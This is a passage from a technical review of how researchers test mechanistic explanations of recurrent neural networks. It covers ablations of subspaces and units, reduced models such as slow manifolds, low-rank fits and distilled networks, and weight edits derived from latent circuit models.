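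Across the test reviews, the ablation reduced accuracy by about as much as shuffling the words of each review, which lowers accuracy by about 4 percentage points. Removing a random three-dimensional subspace had a negligible effect.

This is good evidence that the network uses the subspace to handle context, because the explanation predicted both what the network would lose and what it would keep. But the intact network scores only about 2.3 points more than a bag-of-words classifier, so one might expect losing context alone to lower the score by about that much, and the actual loss is larger. The extra loss could be general damage, or it could arise because training adjusted the network's response to each word to work in combination with the effects of context. One could test this by giving the ablated network shuffled reviews. Shuffling destroys the context, so if the subspace only handles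 context, removing it should lower the score only slightly further.

The random subspace is a weak control because removing it hardly changes the network's activity. The paper numbers the network's modes up to at least 194, so the network has at least that many units, and three random dimensions contain, on average, at most about 1.5% of the squared length of any state. A matched control should remove as much activity as the modifier subspace does.

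The running total depends on the left eigenvector, so removing the subspace could change the total even if the subspace is orthogonal to the line attractor. The evidence that the total was preserved comes from running the ablated network.

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo also trained a network on an artificial language, in which "extremely" doubles the value of the next word and "not" reverses the next four. Here they removed components along individual left eigenvectors once, just after the modifier. Removing one fast-decaying mode eliminated the effect of "extremely" on "bad", and removing one oscillating pair eliminated the effect of "not". They ranked the modes by the damage each removal did, and this selection alone would make the largest effect less surprising. But the same modes also stood out in the angles between the left eigenvectors and the displacements that the modifiers caused.

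### A specific effect on 68 reviews

The network's initial state, which training had also adjusted, had a much smaller effect. This state lies far from the line attractor and has a large component in the modifier subspace. According to Maheswaranathan and Sussillo, it acts like the word "extremely" and emphasises the first words of a review.

Removing the two-dimensional modifier subspace from only the initial state lowered test accuracy by 0.17%, or 68 reviews, and training accuracy by 0.23%, or 1,150 reviews. Removing a random plane had no effect on accuracy.

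These are net changes, so they don't show how many reviews the ablation affected. If it changed the classification of $n$ reviews at random, the net change would typically be about $\sqrt n$. A loss of 68 is more than twice $\sqrt n$ unless the ablation changed the classification of more than about 1,150 test reviews. For the training reviews, the corresponding threshold is about 330,000 out of 500,000, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

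However, almost any sufficiently large change to the initial state might do some harm, because training adjusted that state to improve performance on the training reviews. A random plane contains only about 1% of the initial state's squared length, so removing it hardly tests this possibility. A better control would move the initial state equally far in a direction that does not change the emphasis.

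If the explanation is right, the effect should be small. Deflections in the two modifier dimensions decay with average time constants of 2.6 and 4.3 words, so at most about 10% of the emphasis remains after the first 10 words, which are a small part of an average review. A sharper test would be to predict which reviews should change, such as close decisions whose opening words are strongly positive or negative.

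If the effect persisted with a better control, it would show that some of the network's answers depend on this part of the initial state. It would not show that the emphasis explains much of the network's performance, because 0.17 points is about 7% of the network's advantage over the bag-of-words classifier. It also would not show that another network needs a special initial state, since one trained without it might compensate in some other way.

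The evidence about the ends of reviews is even weaker. The last words of a review also have extra influence, because part of their effect on the readout has not yet decayed. When Maheswaranathan and Sussillo added 50 blank tokens to let this effect decay, the network misclassified 20 more test reviews and 1,000 more training reviews. Removing two decaying modes reduced or eliminated the extra influence of individual words, but the accuracy figures come from adding blank tokens, not from removing the modes.

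### A single fixed point that does not explain switching

Ablation can also provide evidence for a mechanism that the fixed points do not reveal. Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, trained networks to imitate systems that switch at random between a few hidden states, each with its own output probabilities. The networks' only input was random noise.

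Without input, the trained networks always settled at a single fixed point. With noise, they moved around closed orbits, spending most of their time in slow regions that corresponded to different outputs and crossing quickly between them. The single fixed point therefore does not explain the switching, and neither does the mechanism one might expect, in which noise pushes the network between stable fixed points, one for each hidden state.

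In a network that imitated a two-state system, Torre and colleagues found two groups of three "kick neurons", one group for each direction of switching. These units are silent while the state is in a slow region and become active as it leaves. About 70 other units, in two groups, accumulate the noise and drive the kick neurons.

The researchers started the intact and altered networks from the same states and ran them for 60 steps with identical noise. Silencing the kick neurons, or removing the noise input to the units that drive them, trapped the state in its current slow region. Altering units outside the noise-accumulating groups did not stop the state from switching regions. Doubling the kick neurons' activity, or the noise that drives them, made the state overshoot the opposite region.

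Zero is an unusually good replacement value here because the kick neurons are already silent in the slow regions. Holding them at zero does not disturb the state there and only prevents the activity that, according to the explanation, is necessary for leaving those regions.

The silencing and doubling experiments make general damage a less likely explanation, because their effects differed and both fit the proposed mechanism. But the reported controls mainly test the source of the noise. Silencing other groups of three units with similar activity during a switch would test whether the effect is specific to the kick neurons. Since each group handles one direction, silencing only one should block switching in that direction but not the other.

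### Removing clusters of units

If a network performs several tasks, an experimenter can check whether an ablation impairs only the tasks that use the removed mechanism. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) trained networks on 15 related tasks, such as remembering a direction and later responding in the same or the opposite direction. Tasks that needed the same computation often shared fixed points. For example, several memory tasks used the same ring attractor.

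In a 128-unit network, the researchers grouped units according to the parts of the tasks in which their activity varied most. They then set a group's outputs to zero for a whole trial and searched for the fixed points again. Removing one group impaired only tasks with a delayed response. While the stimulus was on, the removal hardly changed the fixed points or the path of the state. During the response, the ring attractor normally rotates into a position where the readout can detect it, but without these units it barely rotated.

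Five other examples also had selective effects. For example, removing the units associated with opposite responses had little effect on tasks that required responding in the same direction as the stimulus. Recomputing the fixed points makes these results much more informative than a drop in accuracy, because it shows what happened to the structure named in the explanation.

Driscoll and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold for dividing units into groups is arbitrary, and for two of the six examples they combined neighbouring groups. Setting a unit's output to zero may not be a neutral way to remove it, because these units' activation function gives only positive outputs. The selectivity of the effects is reassuring, but replacing the outputs with their means would be a useful check.

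Removing units works less well when a network spreads each computation across all of them. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) compared several ways of separating two tasks in networks trained on 11 tasks. One task was to respond opposite to a stimulus, and the other was to judge which of two stimuli was stronger. The researchers looked for a double dissociation, in which removing one part impairs only the first task and removing another impairs only the second.

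They measured this with an index that is higher when the effects are more selective. In a network whose units could take positive and negative values, removing units chosen for their apparent specialisation gave an index of 0.00, and searching for a better division of the units raised it only to 0.08. Removing subspaces at every step gave 0.37 when the subspaces were orthogonal and 0.47 when they could be oblique. In a network with only positive outputs, all the methods gave between 0.59 and 0.73, and orthogonal subspaces did slightly better than oblique ones.

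Failing to find specialised units is weak evidence against a mechanism that uses specialised directions. Saha and colleagues trained their subspaces to contain enough information for each task, then tested the ablations on held-out data. The held-out test matters because a flexible search can easily find directions that fit only the data used to choose them.

### Random noise on all the weights

Sussillo and Barak added Gaussian noise to all the recurrent weights of their moving-average network, rather than to selected ones. The noise had standard deviations from 0.0000001 to 0.1. At each level they made 50 altered networks and tested each on 1,000 examples.

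When the standard deviation was 0.006, the output drifted, but its mean squared error stayed below 0.01 on average. The sheet of slow points remained in about the same place, although motion on it was faster and one fixed point had separated from it.

A rough calculation shows why drift is the expected fault. If the left and right eigenvectors are parallel, noise of this size typically changes the eigenvalue of a stored value by up to about 0.006 per second. Over 30 seconds, the longest gap between pulses, the value would then shrink by up to about 16% or grow by up to about 20%. The noise also adds a constant drift, which this calculation ignores.

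The result shows that the network doesn't need perfectly tuned slow points to do the task reasonably well. It also links worse performance to faster motion on the sheet, as the explanation predicts. But noise on every weight affects all possible mechanisms at once, so it can't show that the slow points are what the task depends on. (Weight changes derived from a smaller circuit can be more specific.)

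### How backups hide a real role

An ablation can have no effect even when the removed part contributes to the behaviour. Khemais (2026) gives an example in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*. A network should give input A a positive score and input B a negative score. Two components each contribute +1 on A and −0.5 on B, for totals of +2 and −1.

Deleting one component on input B leaves −0.5, so the answer is still right. Replacing its contribution with the one from input A gives +0.5, which reverses the answer. The deletion suggests that the component is unnecessary, while the replacement suggests that it controls the decision. The other component makes the same contribution before and after the deletion, so the network has not compensated for the deletion.

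Khemais found a similar disagreement in a small transformer. Replacing the output of one component with its value from another input reversed 85% of the decisions. But with the weights feeding that component ablated, the network still answered 57% of the inputs correctly.

Finding backups requires removing parts together. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) compares how much each component of a transformer matters in the intact network with how much it matters after another component has been removed. A component that matters much more after the removal is a candidate backup. When the replacement values are random, the method uses the same ones for both measurements, so that a difference between draws can't be mistaken for the effect of a backup.

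Recurrent networks can also rebuild what an experimenter removes. The maze networks that kept receiving the maze recovered after researchers erased their state, so their final answers would not show how much they normally relied on that state. Repeating the removal at every step would prevent this kind of recovery.

### Which parts of the theory apply to recurrent networks

Khemais proves three main results about low-rank weight ablations, which remove a few directions from a network's weights. The first gives the conditions under which a deletion makes a network produce the same answer for two inputs it should treat differently. The second quantifies how much deleting or replacing a component changes the score. These two results assume that the score is linear in a sum of separate contributions and that deleting one contribution leaves the others unchanged.

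Both results apply exactly to a recurrent network with a linear readout if the experimenter changes only the final state. Suppose the Jacobian at $h^*$ has a full set of eigenvectors. Any final state $h_T$, however far from $h^*$, is then a sum of modes:

$$h_T = h^* + \sum_a r_a\alpha_a,\qquad \alpha_a=\ell_a^\top(h_T-h^*).$$

With readout weights $w$, deleting mode $a$ changes the score by $-(w\cdot r_a)\alpha_a$. Replacing it with the value $\alpha_a'$ from another run changes the score by $(w\cdot r_a)(\alpha_a'-\alpha_a)$. The network's nonlinearity doesn't affect these changes because only the readout remains to be applied. Khemais also warns that deleting a contribution differs from projecting the whole state orthogonally, for the same reason that the two projections gave different results in the two-unit network.

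An earlier deletion is different because the network computes all later states from the altered one. The modes evolve separately in the linear model, so deleting one still leaves the others unchanged, but this is true of the real network only to the extent that the linear model is accurate.

The assumption failed badly in the negation experiment. Removing the modifier subspace at every step reduced accuracy by about 4 points, because it changed how the network responded to later words. The formula for the final state would predict little effect, since the subspace is orthogonal to the line attractor, which is aligned with the readout weights.

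The third result measures this kind of interaction between an attention head and the layer that follows it in the same transformer block. Its formula does not apply to recurrent networks, but the Taylor expansion behind it does. Removing a small vector $\eta$ from the state changes the next state by $-J\eta$ plus an error of order $\lVert\eta\rVert^2$, where $J$ is the Jacobian at the current state. As with forecasts, these errors can build up over many steps.

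All of Khemais's experiments used small transformers, so they don't show how well the additive theory works for trained recurrent networks. Across 39 ablations, the theory's predictions tended to be less accurate when interactions were larger (rank correlation −0.83). A cutoff that separated good predictions from bad ones in the first 14 ablations failed on the full set.

### How general damage imitates a role

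Removing almost any large part of a network's activity will eventually impair its performance, and the hardest task may fail first. So if an ablation impairs only one task, that doesn't show that the removed part was specific to that task. A double dissociation, in which one ablation impairs only the first task and another impairs only the second, is stronger evidence because a difference in difficulty can't explain it.

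The type of error can also help distinguish the loss of a specific function from general damage. In the transformer that still answered 57% of inputs correctly, Khemais had removed a component thought to control whether the network decoded a symbol before looking it up. After the ablation, 99.3% of its answers were either correct or the result of looking up the symbol without decoding it. General damage should have produced a wider range of mistakes.

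A larger ablation can remove an error that a smaller one caused, even when that error was clear and predicted. In another of Khemais's transformers, removing a direction from one attention head made the network decode symbols that it should have read directly, on 93% of the relevant inputs. When he also ablated the next layer, the network answered 99.7% of those inputs correctly, but failed to decode symbols when it should have. The larger ablation alone would have given almost no sign that the head mattered for inputs with symbols to be read directly.

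## Building a reduced model that does the same task

A reduced model tests whether the mechanism that an explanation names is enough to do the task, whereas ablation tests whether the network needs that mechanism. Researchers build a system with fewer variables than the network, give it the same inputs and see whether it does the same task.

How much a reduced model's success supports the explanation depends on what the model was built from. A model that contains the network's own equations will tend to behave like the network whether or not the explanation is right, and a model trained only on the task may solve it differently from the network.

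| Reduced model | What comes from the network | What good performance shows |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted network | The full update, applied to a few directions of the state | Those directions carry enough information for the task |
| Slow-manifold model | A curve or surface that attracts the network's states, and the motion along it | A few variables describe how the network settles under the inputs studied |
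| Fitted network | Recorded activity, which a simpler network learns to reproduce | Some simple circuit can produce this activity |
| Written model | Only the form of the equations, since training on the task sets the numbers | The explanation describes a workable way of doing the task |

### Restricting the network to a few directions

The most direct method is to choose $k$ orthogonal directions of length 1, make them the columns of a matrix $V$, and describe the state by $k$ numbers $z_t$:

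$$z_{t+1} = V^\top F(Vz_t, x_t).$$

At each step, this model expands its $k$ numbers into a full hidden state, runs the original update once, and keeps the part of the result that lies along the chosen directions. It has few variables, but every step still uses the whole network, so it may be no easier to understand.

The projection matters here for the same reason as in ablation. If we restrict the two-unit network to its line attractor, with $V=(1,0)^\top$, the model becomes $z_{t+1}=z_t+u_1$, where $u_1$ is the input to unit 1. This model omits the input to unit 2, although that input changes the memory as much as $u_1$ does. If we instead project with the left eigenvector, we get $z_{t+1}=\ell^\top F(rz_t,x_t)=z_t+u_1+u_2$, which is exactly how the stored value changes in the full network. So a restricted model can fail because of a poor projection even when the line attractor is real.

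In *Operative dimensions in unconstrained connectivity of recurrent neural networks*, Krause, Cook and colleagues (2022) restricted the recurrent weights instead of the state. They trained 20 networks of 100 units to integrate one of two noisy inputs depending on context, and another 20 to produce sine waves. They then replaced the weight matrix $W$ with $QQ^\top W$, where the $k$ columns of $Q$ are the directions they kept. The recurrent input could move the state only along those directions.

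A common way to choose the directions is singular value decomposition, which writes $W$ as a sum of rank-one components ordered by size. In an example network for each task, Krause and colleagues had to keep 88 components for the context task and 86 for the sine-wave task to match the original performance, which they defined as an error of at most four times the full network's. Adding a component sometimes made performance much worse. In the context network, adding the 61st component made trials that should have ended in one choice end in the other. It changed the dynamics only slightly, near where trials begin, but the later dynamics could not correct the error.

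Their alternative uses "operative dimensions". At many states along the network's average trajectories, they found the direction whose removal from $W$ changes the next state most. This is the direction of the recurrent input at that state, because removing a direction orthogonal to that input changes nothing there. The operative dimensions are therefore, in effect, the principal components of the recurrent input during the task. On average, 15 dimensions were enough for the context task and 29 for sine waves. When the researchers restricted the patterns of activity that $W$ responds to, instead of the directions of its output, they needed 27 and 41, respectively.

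A weight matrix can therefore look high-dimensional when the task uses only a small part of it. But this result doesn't confirm a line attractor, because any mechanism whose recurrent input stays within 15 dimensions would give the same result. To test a fixed-point explanation this way, one could keep only the directions specified in the explanation and compare the reduced network with one that keeps the same number of operative dimensions.

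Directions chosen from ordinary runs may also leave out what the network needs for unusual inputs. In *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, Hawes and Nolan (2026) trained networks to control an agent that earns a reward by stopping in one zone of a track. On half the trials no cue marked the zone, so the network had to work out the agent's location by adding up its speed. At every step, the researchers kept only the leading principal components of the network's state. Four components were enough to track location, but the agent earned fewer rewards. It needed 15 components to earn over 99% of the rewards, and more than 35 when its speeds came from a range not used in training.

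Hawes and Nolan also truncated the recurrent weights by singular value. With five components, the network earned over 75% of the rewards, but it needed at least 224 to earn over 99%. At half the usual speed, a network with 128 components earned no rewards on trials without a cue. Their explanation is that the two largest components track location and the many weaker ones correct errors in the tracking. When they changed the speed for a single step, the full network's estimate of location went wrong but recovered on the next step. If they cut the weights to two components before that next step, the estimate did not recover.

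This is good evidence that the weaker components correct errors in these networks, but it is less clear that the task requires high-rank weights. If each state affects the next only through the recurrent weights, then keeping 15 components of the state is equivalent to using a recurrent matrix of rank 15 at most, with adjusted biases and readout. That network earns over 99% of the rewards at ordinary speeds. The figure of 224 may therefore be so high largely because the components were ranked by singular value, as in the networks of Krause and colleagues. With both methods, the reduced model needs more dimensions at new speeds, so researchers should test a reduced model on inputs outside the training range before settling on its size.

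### Following a curved slow manifold

A flat subspace is a poor description of a network whose states settle onto a curve. Consider a network with two variables:

$$x_{t+1}=0.99\,x_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=0.5\,y_t+x_t^2 .$$

The origin is its only fixed point, and it is stable, with eigenvalues 0.99 and 0.5. From any starting state, the network quickly approaches the curve $y\approx 2.08x^2$ and then moves slowly along it towards the origin. The curve is a slow manifold, meaning that a state on it stays on it and nearby states approach it faster than they move along it. A model restricted to the slow eigenvector, which is the horizontal axis, would keep $y$ at zero and so could not predict an output that depends on $y$.

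*Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* computes such curves and surfaces for three trained networks. The method starts from a fixed point and its slowest or unstable eigenvectors, then fits one polynomial to simulated trajectories to get the shape of the manifold and another to get the motion along it. The theory guarantees that the manifold exists if the eigenvalues meet certain conditions. Unlike the linear model, the polynomial model can have several isolated fixed points.

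A reduced model of the 100-unit network that does the context-dependent task of Mante and colleagues needs only one variable. While the sensory inputs are on, the curve contains two stable fixed points, one for each choice, with an unstable point between them. A fifth-order polynomial reproduced test trajectories with a normalised error of about 0.03.

The model also explains the effect of the evidence differently. Changing the relevant input moves the unstable point along the curve, so the starting state falls on the side that leads to the correct choice. For one weak positive input, the immediate push along the curve points towards the wrong choice, but the network still reaches the right one. However, the polynomial model holds the evidence constant, and the paper treats the fluctuations in the actual task as a small disturbance.

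The paper's reduced model of a sine-wave network has two variables and a stable loop. At one setting, the model oscillates at 1.92 Hz and the network at 1.91 Hz. The normalised trajectory error is about 0.5, much larger than for the decision network. Part of this error could come from the oscillations drifting out of step, since a difference of 0.01 Hz puts them a quarter of a cycle apart after 25 seconds. A model with the right mechanism can therefore still have a large error when its trajectory is compared with the network's moment by moment.

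The paper interprets the decision network's line attractor, with the sensory inputs off, as the slowest manifold of a single stable fixed point. States quickly approach this curve and then move along it more and more slowly, reaching the fixed point only after infinite time.

These two interpretations are hard to tell apart during a normal trial. In the two-variable example, suppose the network stores values of $x=0.2$ and $x=0.4$. The difference between them shrinks from 0.2 to 0.18 after 10 steps, which is easy to miss, but to 0.001 after 500 steps. On a perfect line attractor, the difference would stay at 0.2.

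A long delay can show whether the line is a continuum of fixed points or the slow manifold of one fixed point. The experimenter uses different amounts of evidence to bring the network to several positions along the line, turns off the sensory inputs but keeps the context cue, and runs the network without noise for several time constants of the slowest mode. Positions on a continuum stay spread out, whereas nearby positions on a slow manifold converge on its fixed point. The two choice points are present at every input value explored in the paper, so positions far from the middle should end at one of those instead. If the paper's interpretation is right, the states should therefore gather in at most three places. More clusters would suggest a chain of fixed points along the line.

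Mante and colleagues described their line attractor as approximate, so slow drift alone would not contradict them. The test would show what the approximation leaves out, and how the network would behave with a much longer delay than in training.

### Fitting a simpler network to the activity

Researchers can also train a simpler network to reproduce the activity of a complicated one. Valente, Pillow and Ostojic (2022) did this with low-rank networks in *Extracting computational mechanisms from neural data using low-rank RNNs*. The fitted network has a unit for every recorded unit, but its recurrent weights generate only a few variables, one for each rank.

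A rank-one network was enough to accurately reproduce the activity of ordinary networks trained on the context task, and a rank-two network did so for a task that required deciding whether two stimuli match. The fitted networks also performed the tasks when connected to the original readout, although Valente and colleagues had fitted them only to the activity. Truncating the original weights by singular value required a rank of four or five to perform as well on the context task, and a much higher rank in some networks.

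To check whether the method recovers the real connections, they also fitted activity from networks they knew were low-rank. For the context task, the correlation between the original and fitted weights was only 0.57. It rose to 0.99 after they removed the part of the weights that, according to their theory, does not affect the dynamics. For the matching task, the fit explained 98% of the variance in activity, but the corresponding correlation was only 0.63. A nearly perfect match in activity can therefore leave much of the circuit undetermined, even when the real network is as simple as the fitted one.

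The choice of rank can also determine the mechanism in advance. A rank-one network described by its activities allows only input modulation, while the trained networks of Pagan and colleagues mostly used selection-vector modulation. A rank-one fit could therefore match a trained network's activity and choices through a mechanism that the trained network does not use. A higher rank allows both mechanisms, but if they fit the activity equally well, distinguishing them still requires a state push like the one used on networks P and Q.

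Once researchers have a low-rank network, they can test which features of its weights matter by resampling its connectivity, as Dubreuil and colleagues did in 2022. They fit a probability distribution to the weights, draw new weights from it at random and test whether the new network still does the task. If it does, the task depends on the statistics of the weights and not on their individual values. According to Valente and colleagues, the earlier work found that low-rank networks select the relevant input with two populations of units whose gains change with context. Their own rank-one fits contained two populations like these, and context changed their gains in opposite ways.

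Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2020), in *Reverse-engineering Recurrent Neural Network solutions to a hierarchical inference task for mice*, reduced a 50-unit network to two units. In their task, a faint stimulus appears on the left or the right, and the network has to report the side. One side is more likely for a block of 20 to 100 trials, then the other becomes more likely without warning. The network therefore has to track both the current stimulus and which side the current block favors. They projected the 50-unit network's hidden state onto one direction for the stimulus and one for the block, then trained the two-unit network to reproduce the two resulting numbers at every step, a method they call distillation.

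The distilled network answered 86.87% of trials correctly, compared with 85.50% for the original large network. This small advantage means little, because the distilled network's score depends on the size of its readout weights, which the researchers could choose freely. A comparison with other two-unit networks is more informative. Schaeffer and colleagues trained one on the large network's outputs and another on the task itself. They report that only the distilled network, which was trained on hidden states, reproduced the large network's pattern of motion and the way its choices depended on the stimulus.

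The two-unit network trained directly on the task failed to recognise blocks, even after four times as many training steps. The distilled network shows that two units are enough, so the problem must lie in the training. Failing to train a small model to do a task is therefore weak evidence against the explanation the model was meant to test.

The distilled network is small enough to analyse by hand. With $s$ for its belief about the stimulus and $b$ for its belief about the block, it is

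$$\begin{pmatrix} s_t\\ b_t\end{pmatrix}=\tanh\left[\begin{pmatrix}0.54&0.31\\0.19&0.84\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}s_{t-1}\\b_{t-1}\end{pmatrix}+\text{inputs}\right].$$

At the origin, the Jacobian is the matrix itself. Its eigenvalues are 0.975 and 0.405, which correspond to time constants of about 40 steps and 1 step. The left eigenvector of the slow mode is proportional to $(1, 2.3)$. An observation of size 1 on the right adds 0.20 to $s$ and 0.04 to $b$, so it excites the slow mode by $0.20+2.3\times0.04\approx0.29$. About 69% of this comes through the stimulus unit, so most of the information about the block that the distilled network retains enters through its belief about the current stimulus. This fits another finding by Schaeffer and colleagues, that a single trial moves the large network's belief about the block further than it moves an ideal observer's.

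Schaeffer and colleagues describe the large network as having a line attractor when it receives no stimulus or feedback, but the distilled network's only fixed point without input is the origin. The distilled network's memory of the block should therefore lose half its strength in about 28 steps, though the figure could be anywhere from 20 to 45 because the paper rounds the weights to two decimal places. New observations normally refresh the memory before it fades. Running the large network through a long blank period would show whether its memory also decays or whether the distilled network's decay is an error in the fit.

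Another reduced model is Langdon and Engel's latent circuit model, in which task variables interact through a small recurrent circuit (*Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*). *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (2021) uses switching linear systems.

### Writing a model from the explanation

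Instead of extracting a model from the network, researchers can write one from the explanation and train it on the task. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo did this for their sentiment GRU, combining a running total of sentiment with short-lived modifier effects. In simplified form, their model gives a review the score

$$b+\sum_t\bigl(\beta[w_t]+c(t)\,\gamma[w_t]\bigr).$$

Here $\beta[w_t]$ is the ordinary weight of the word at position $t$, and $\gamma[w_t]$ is how much a modifier changes it. The factor $c(t)$ changes when a modifier appears and then decays exponentially. The model learns a strength and time constant for each of 400 modifiers. Without the second term, the model is a bag-of-words classifier.

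They also trained versions that give extra weight to the beginning and end of a review. The table shows their accuracy on the Yelp reviews. The last column shows each model's gain over plain word counts divided by the GRU's gain of 2.27 percentage points.

| Model | Extra parameters | Accuracy | Share of the GRU's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 0 | 93.57% | 0% |
| With emphasis on the beginning and end | 4 | 93.99% | 19% |
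| With modifiers that rescale the ordinary weights | 800 | 94.76% | 52% |
| With modifiers that have their own weights | about 270,000 | 95.40% | 81% |
| With modifiers and emphasis, each with their own weights | about 450,000 | 95.63% | 91% |
| GRU | not comparable | 95.84% | 100% |

The largest model recovers $(95.63-93.57)/(95.84-93.57)=2.06/2.27=91\%$ of the GRU's gain. If modifiers had recovered only a tenth of the gain, the explanation would have failed this test, because the GRU would probably have been relying on something else. The version with 800 extra parameters recovers only about half of the gain, but it is arguably better evidence than the largest model because it has much less freedom to learn something outside the explanation.

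Another comparison supports the explanation. Adding emphasis on the beginning and end to a model that already has modifiers raises accuracy by 0.23 points. When Maheswaranathan and Sussillo removed the corresponding effects from the GRU, accuracy fell by 0.17 points for the beginning and 0.05 for the end, or 0.22 in total. The close match may be partly luck, since adding the emphasis also gave the model about 180,000 more weights.

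The written model and the GRU can produce matching effects through different processes. The written model emphasises the last words by using their distance from the end of the review, so it needs the review's length in advance. The GRU doesn't have this information and emphasises the last words only because their effects have not yet decayed.

Results on IMDB film reviews show why accuracy can't establish the mechanism. The largest written model scores 90.75%, the GRU 89.63% and plain word counts 89.47%. By the same formula, the model recovers $1.28/0.16=800\%$ of the GRU's gain over word counts. It recovers 60% of the gain for the LSTM, which scores 91.59%. On Yelp, it recovers 139% of the LSTM's gain. A share above 100% means the model has learned something useful that the network has not, or has learned the same thing better.

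The reduced model's 91% accuracy on Yelp shows that word counts and decaying modifiers are enough to get nearly all of the GRU's accuracy, but the GRU may get its accuracy in another way. *Structure, disorder, and dynamics in task-trained recurrent neural circuits* (Clark, Bordelon and colleagues, 2026) describes a conventionally trained network as a single point in a vast space of solutions compatible with its task. Training a reduced model on the same task finds another solution, which may not work like the network's.

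### Checks that go beyond accuracy

The simplest further check is whether the model and the network make the same mistakes. The GRU misclassifies about 1,660 of the roughly 40,000 reviews in the Yelp test set, and the largest written model misclassifies about 1,750. The model could share all of the GRU's errors or none of them, so the two could agree on anywhere from 91.5% to 99.8% of the reviews. On IMDB the possible range is wider, from 80.4% to 98.9%.

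If their errors were independent, the GRU and the written model would share only about 73 on Yelp. Sharing more than that would be weak evidence of a common mechanism, because some reviews are hard for any classifier. A better baseline is the number of errors the GRU shares with a classifier that uses only word counts. A reasonable upper limit is the number it shares with a second GRU trained from different initial weights. If the written model captures the mechanism, it should share nearly that many errors with the first GRU.

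Comparing the scores gives a more sensitive test than comparing the answers. Both systems rely heavily on the sentiment of single words, so their raw scores will correlate whether or not they handle context the same way. One can use regression to remove the part of each score that word counts predict, then correlate the remainders, which the modifiers are supposed to explain.

Unusual inputs can reveal differences that don't show up on ordinary reviews, as the new speeds did in the navigation networks. For the sentiment GRU, one could put neutral words between "not" and "good" and measure how quickly the effect of "not" fades. The GRU's modifier time constants are 2.6 and 4.3 words, so about 15% and 31% of the corresponding deflections should remain after five neutral words. The written model learned its time constants from the review labels, without access to the GRU's hidden states. If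 the effect of "not" faded at the same rate in both models, that would be evidence that they share a mechanism, which their accuracy can't show.

The same inputs can test an equally small model built on a rival explanation, such as that the GRU responds to particular word pairs like "not good". Maheswaranathan and Sussillo mention earlier work in which adding word pairs substantially improved bag-of-words classifiers. For a fair comparison, researchers should also give the word-pair model about 450,000 extra parameters and tune it just as carefully. If it also reached about 95.6%, the recovered share would support both explanations equally. But the word-pair model predicts that a single neutral word between "not" and "good" will remove the effect, while the decaying-modifier model predicts a gradual decline.

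Researchers can also make corresponding changes to the model and the network and compare the effects. Switching off the modifier term in the written model should change its answers on many of the same reviews as removing the modifier subspace from the GRU, and should reduce accuracy by a similar amount. For the distilled two-unit network, the left eigenvector predicts that a small push to the stimulus belief will have about 44% as much lasting effect on the block belief as an equal push to the block belief itself. If the 50-unit network gave a very different ratio, the two-unit network would be a poor guide to how the larger network updates its memory, despite their similar accuracy.

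## Carrying a reduced model's predictions back into the full network

A reduced model can match a network's activity almost perfectly even if its connections correspond to nothing in the network. Suppose nodes A and B of a small model always have equal activity, and either could drive a third node, C. A model in which only A drives C then fits the data as well as one in which only B does. Cutting the connection from A to C removes C's input in the first model but doesn't affect C in the second. To find out which model is right, one has to make the corresponding cut in the full network, which requires a rule for translating a change in one connection of the small model into a change in the network's weights.

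### An eight-node circuit in a 50-unit network

Langdon and Engel provide such a rule for their latent circuit model. They trained networks of 50 units, 40 excitatory and 10 inhibitory, on the context-dependent decision task with motion and colour. Each network has six inputs, two each for context, motion and colour, and two outputs, one each for left and right choices.

The latent circuit has one node for each input and output, eight in all. Their activities $x$ follow

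$$\dot x = -x + f(wx + w_{\text{in}}u),$$

where $w$ holds the connections between nodes and $f$ is the rectified linear function (ReLU), which replaces negative values with zero. The full network obeys the same kind of equation, with weights $W$. The model assumes that the network's activity is

$$y = Qx,$$

where $Q$ has 50 rows and eight orthonormal columns, meaning that each column has length 1 and is at right angles to the others. Column $q_i$ is the pattern of activity across the 50 units that represents node $i$. Fitting adjusts $Q$ and the circuit's connections together, so that $Qx$ matches the recorded activity and the circuit also produces the right outputs. It never uses $W$.

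The fit reached $r^2 = 0.96$ on test data. Eight principal components contain 97.9% of the variance in the network's activity, so eight dimensions were bound to be nearly enough to describe it, but the fit shows that a circuit of eight interacting nodes can also generate it.

The fitted connections suggest that the circuit suppresses irrelevant evidence before it can drive a choice. Right motion and red excite the right-choice node, and left motion and green excite the left-choice node. The motion-context node inhibits both colour nodes, and the colour-context node inhibits both motion nodes.

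### Translating a connection into weights

The translation relies on an invariant subspace, which is a set of directions that activity never leaves once it is inside. For the weights, invariance means that $WQ = Qw$ for some small matrix $w$. Since the columns of $Q$ are orthonormal, $Q^\top Q = I$, and $Q^\top q_i = e_i$, the vector with 1 in position $i$ and 0 elsewhere. So

$$Q^\top W Q = Q^\top Q w = w,$$
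$$Q^\top (W + \epsilon\, q_i q_j^\top)\, Q = w + \epsilon\, e_i e_j^\top .$$

Adding $\epsilon\, q_i q_j^\top$ to the full network's weights therefore changes only the reduced model's connection from node $j$ to node $i$, by $\epsilon$. The edit changes many of the full network's weights slightly. The subspace stays invariant because the edit only adds activity along $q_i$.

If invariance is only approximate, the edit still changes $Q^\top WQ$ by exactly $\epsilon\, e_i e_j^\top$, since that step uses only orthonormality. But $Q^\top WQ$ no longer determines what the network does. Consider a linear network with two units and the one-step matrix

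$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.25\\ 0.2 & 0.5\end{pmatrix},$$

and a small model whose only node is unit 1. The model has a weight of 0.9, so it predicts that a stored value halves in about seven steps. In the network, some activity leaks into unit 2 and comes back, the largest eigenvalue is exactly 1, and part of the value lasts forever. Adding 0.05 to unit 1's connection to itself raises the model's weight to 0.95, which predicts slower decay. The network's largest eigenvalue rises to 1.04, so its activity grows without limit.

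Activity can also enter an invariant subspace from outside. In the two-unit network used throughout, the line attractor is invariant, but briefly perturbing unit 2 still changes the memory. A latent circuit can leave out such effects only if the inputs and noise produce little activity outside its subspace.

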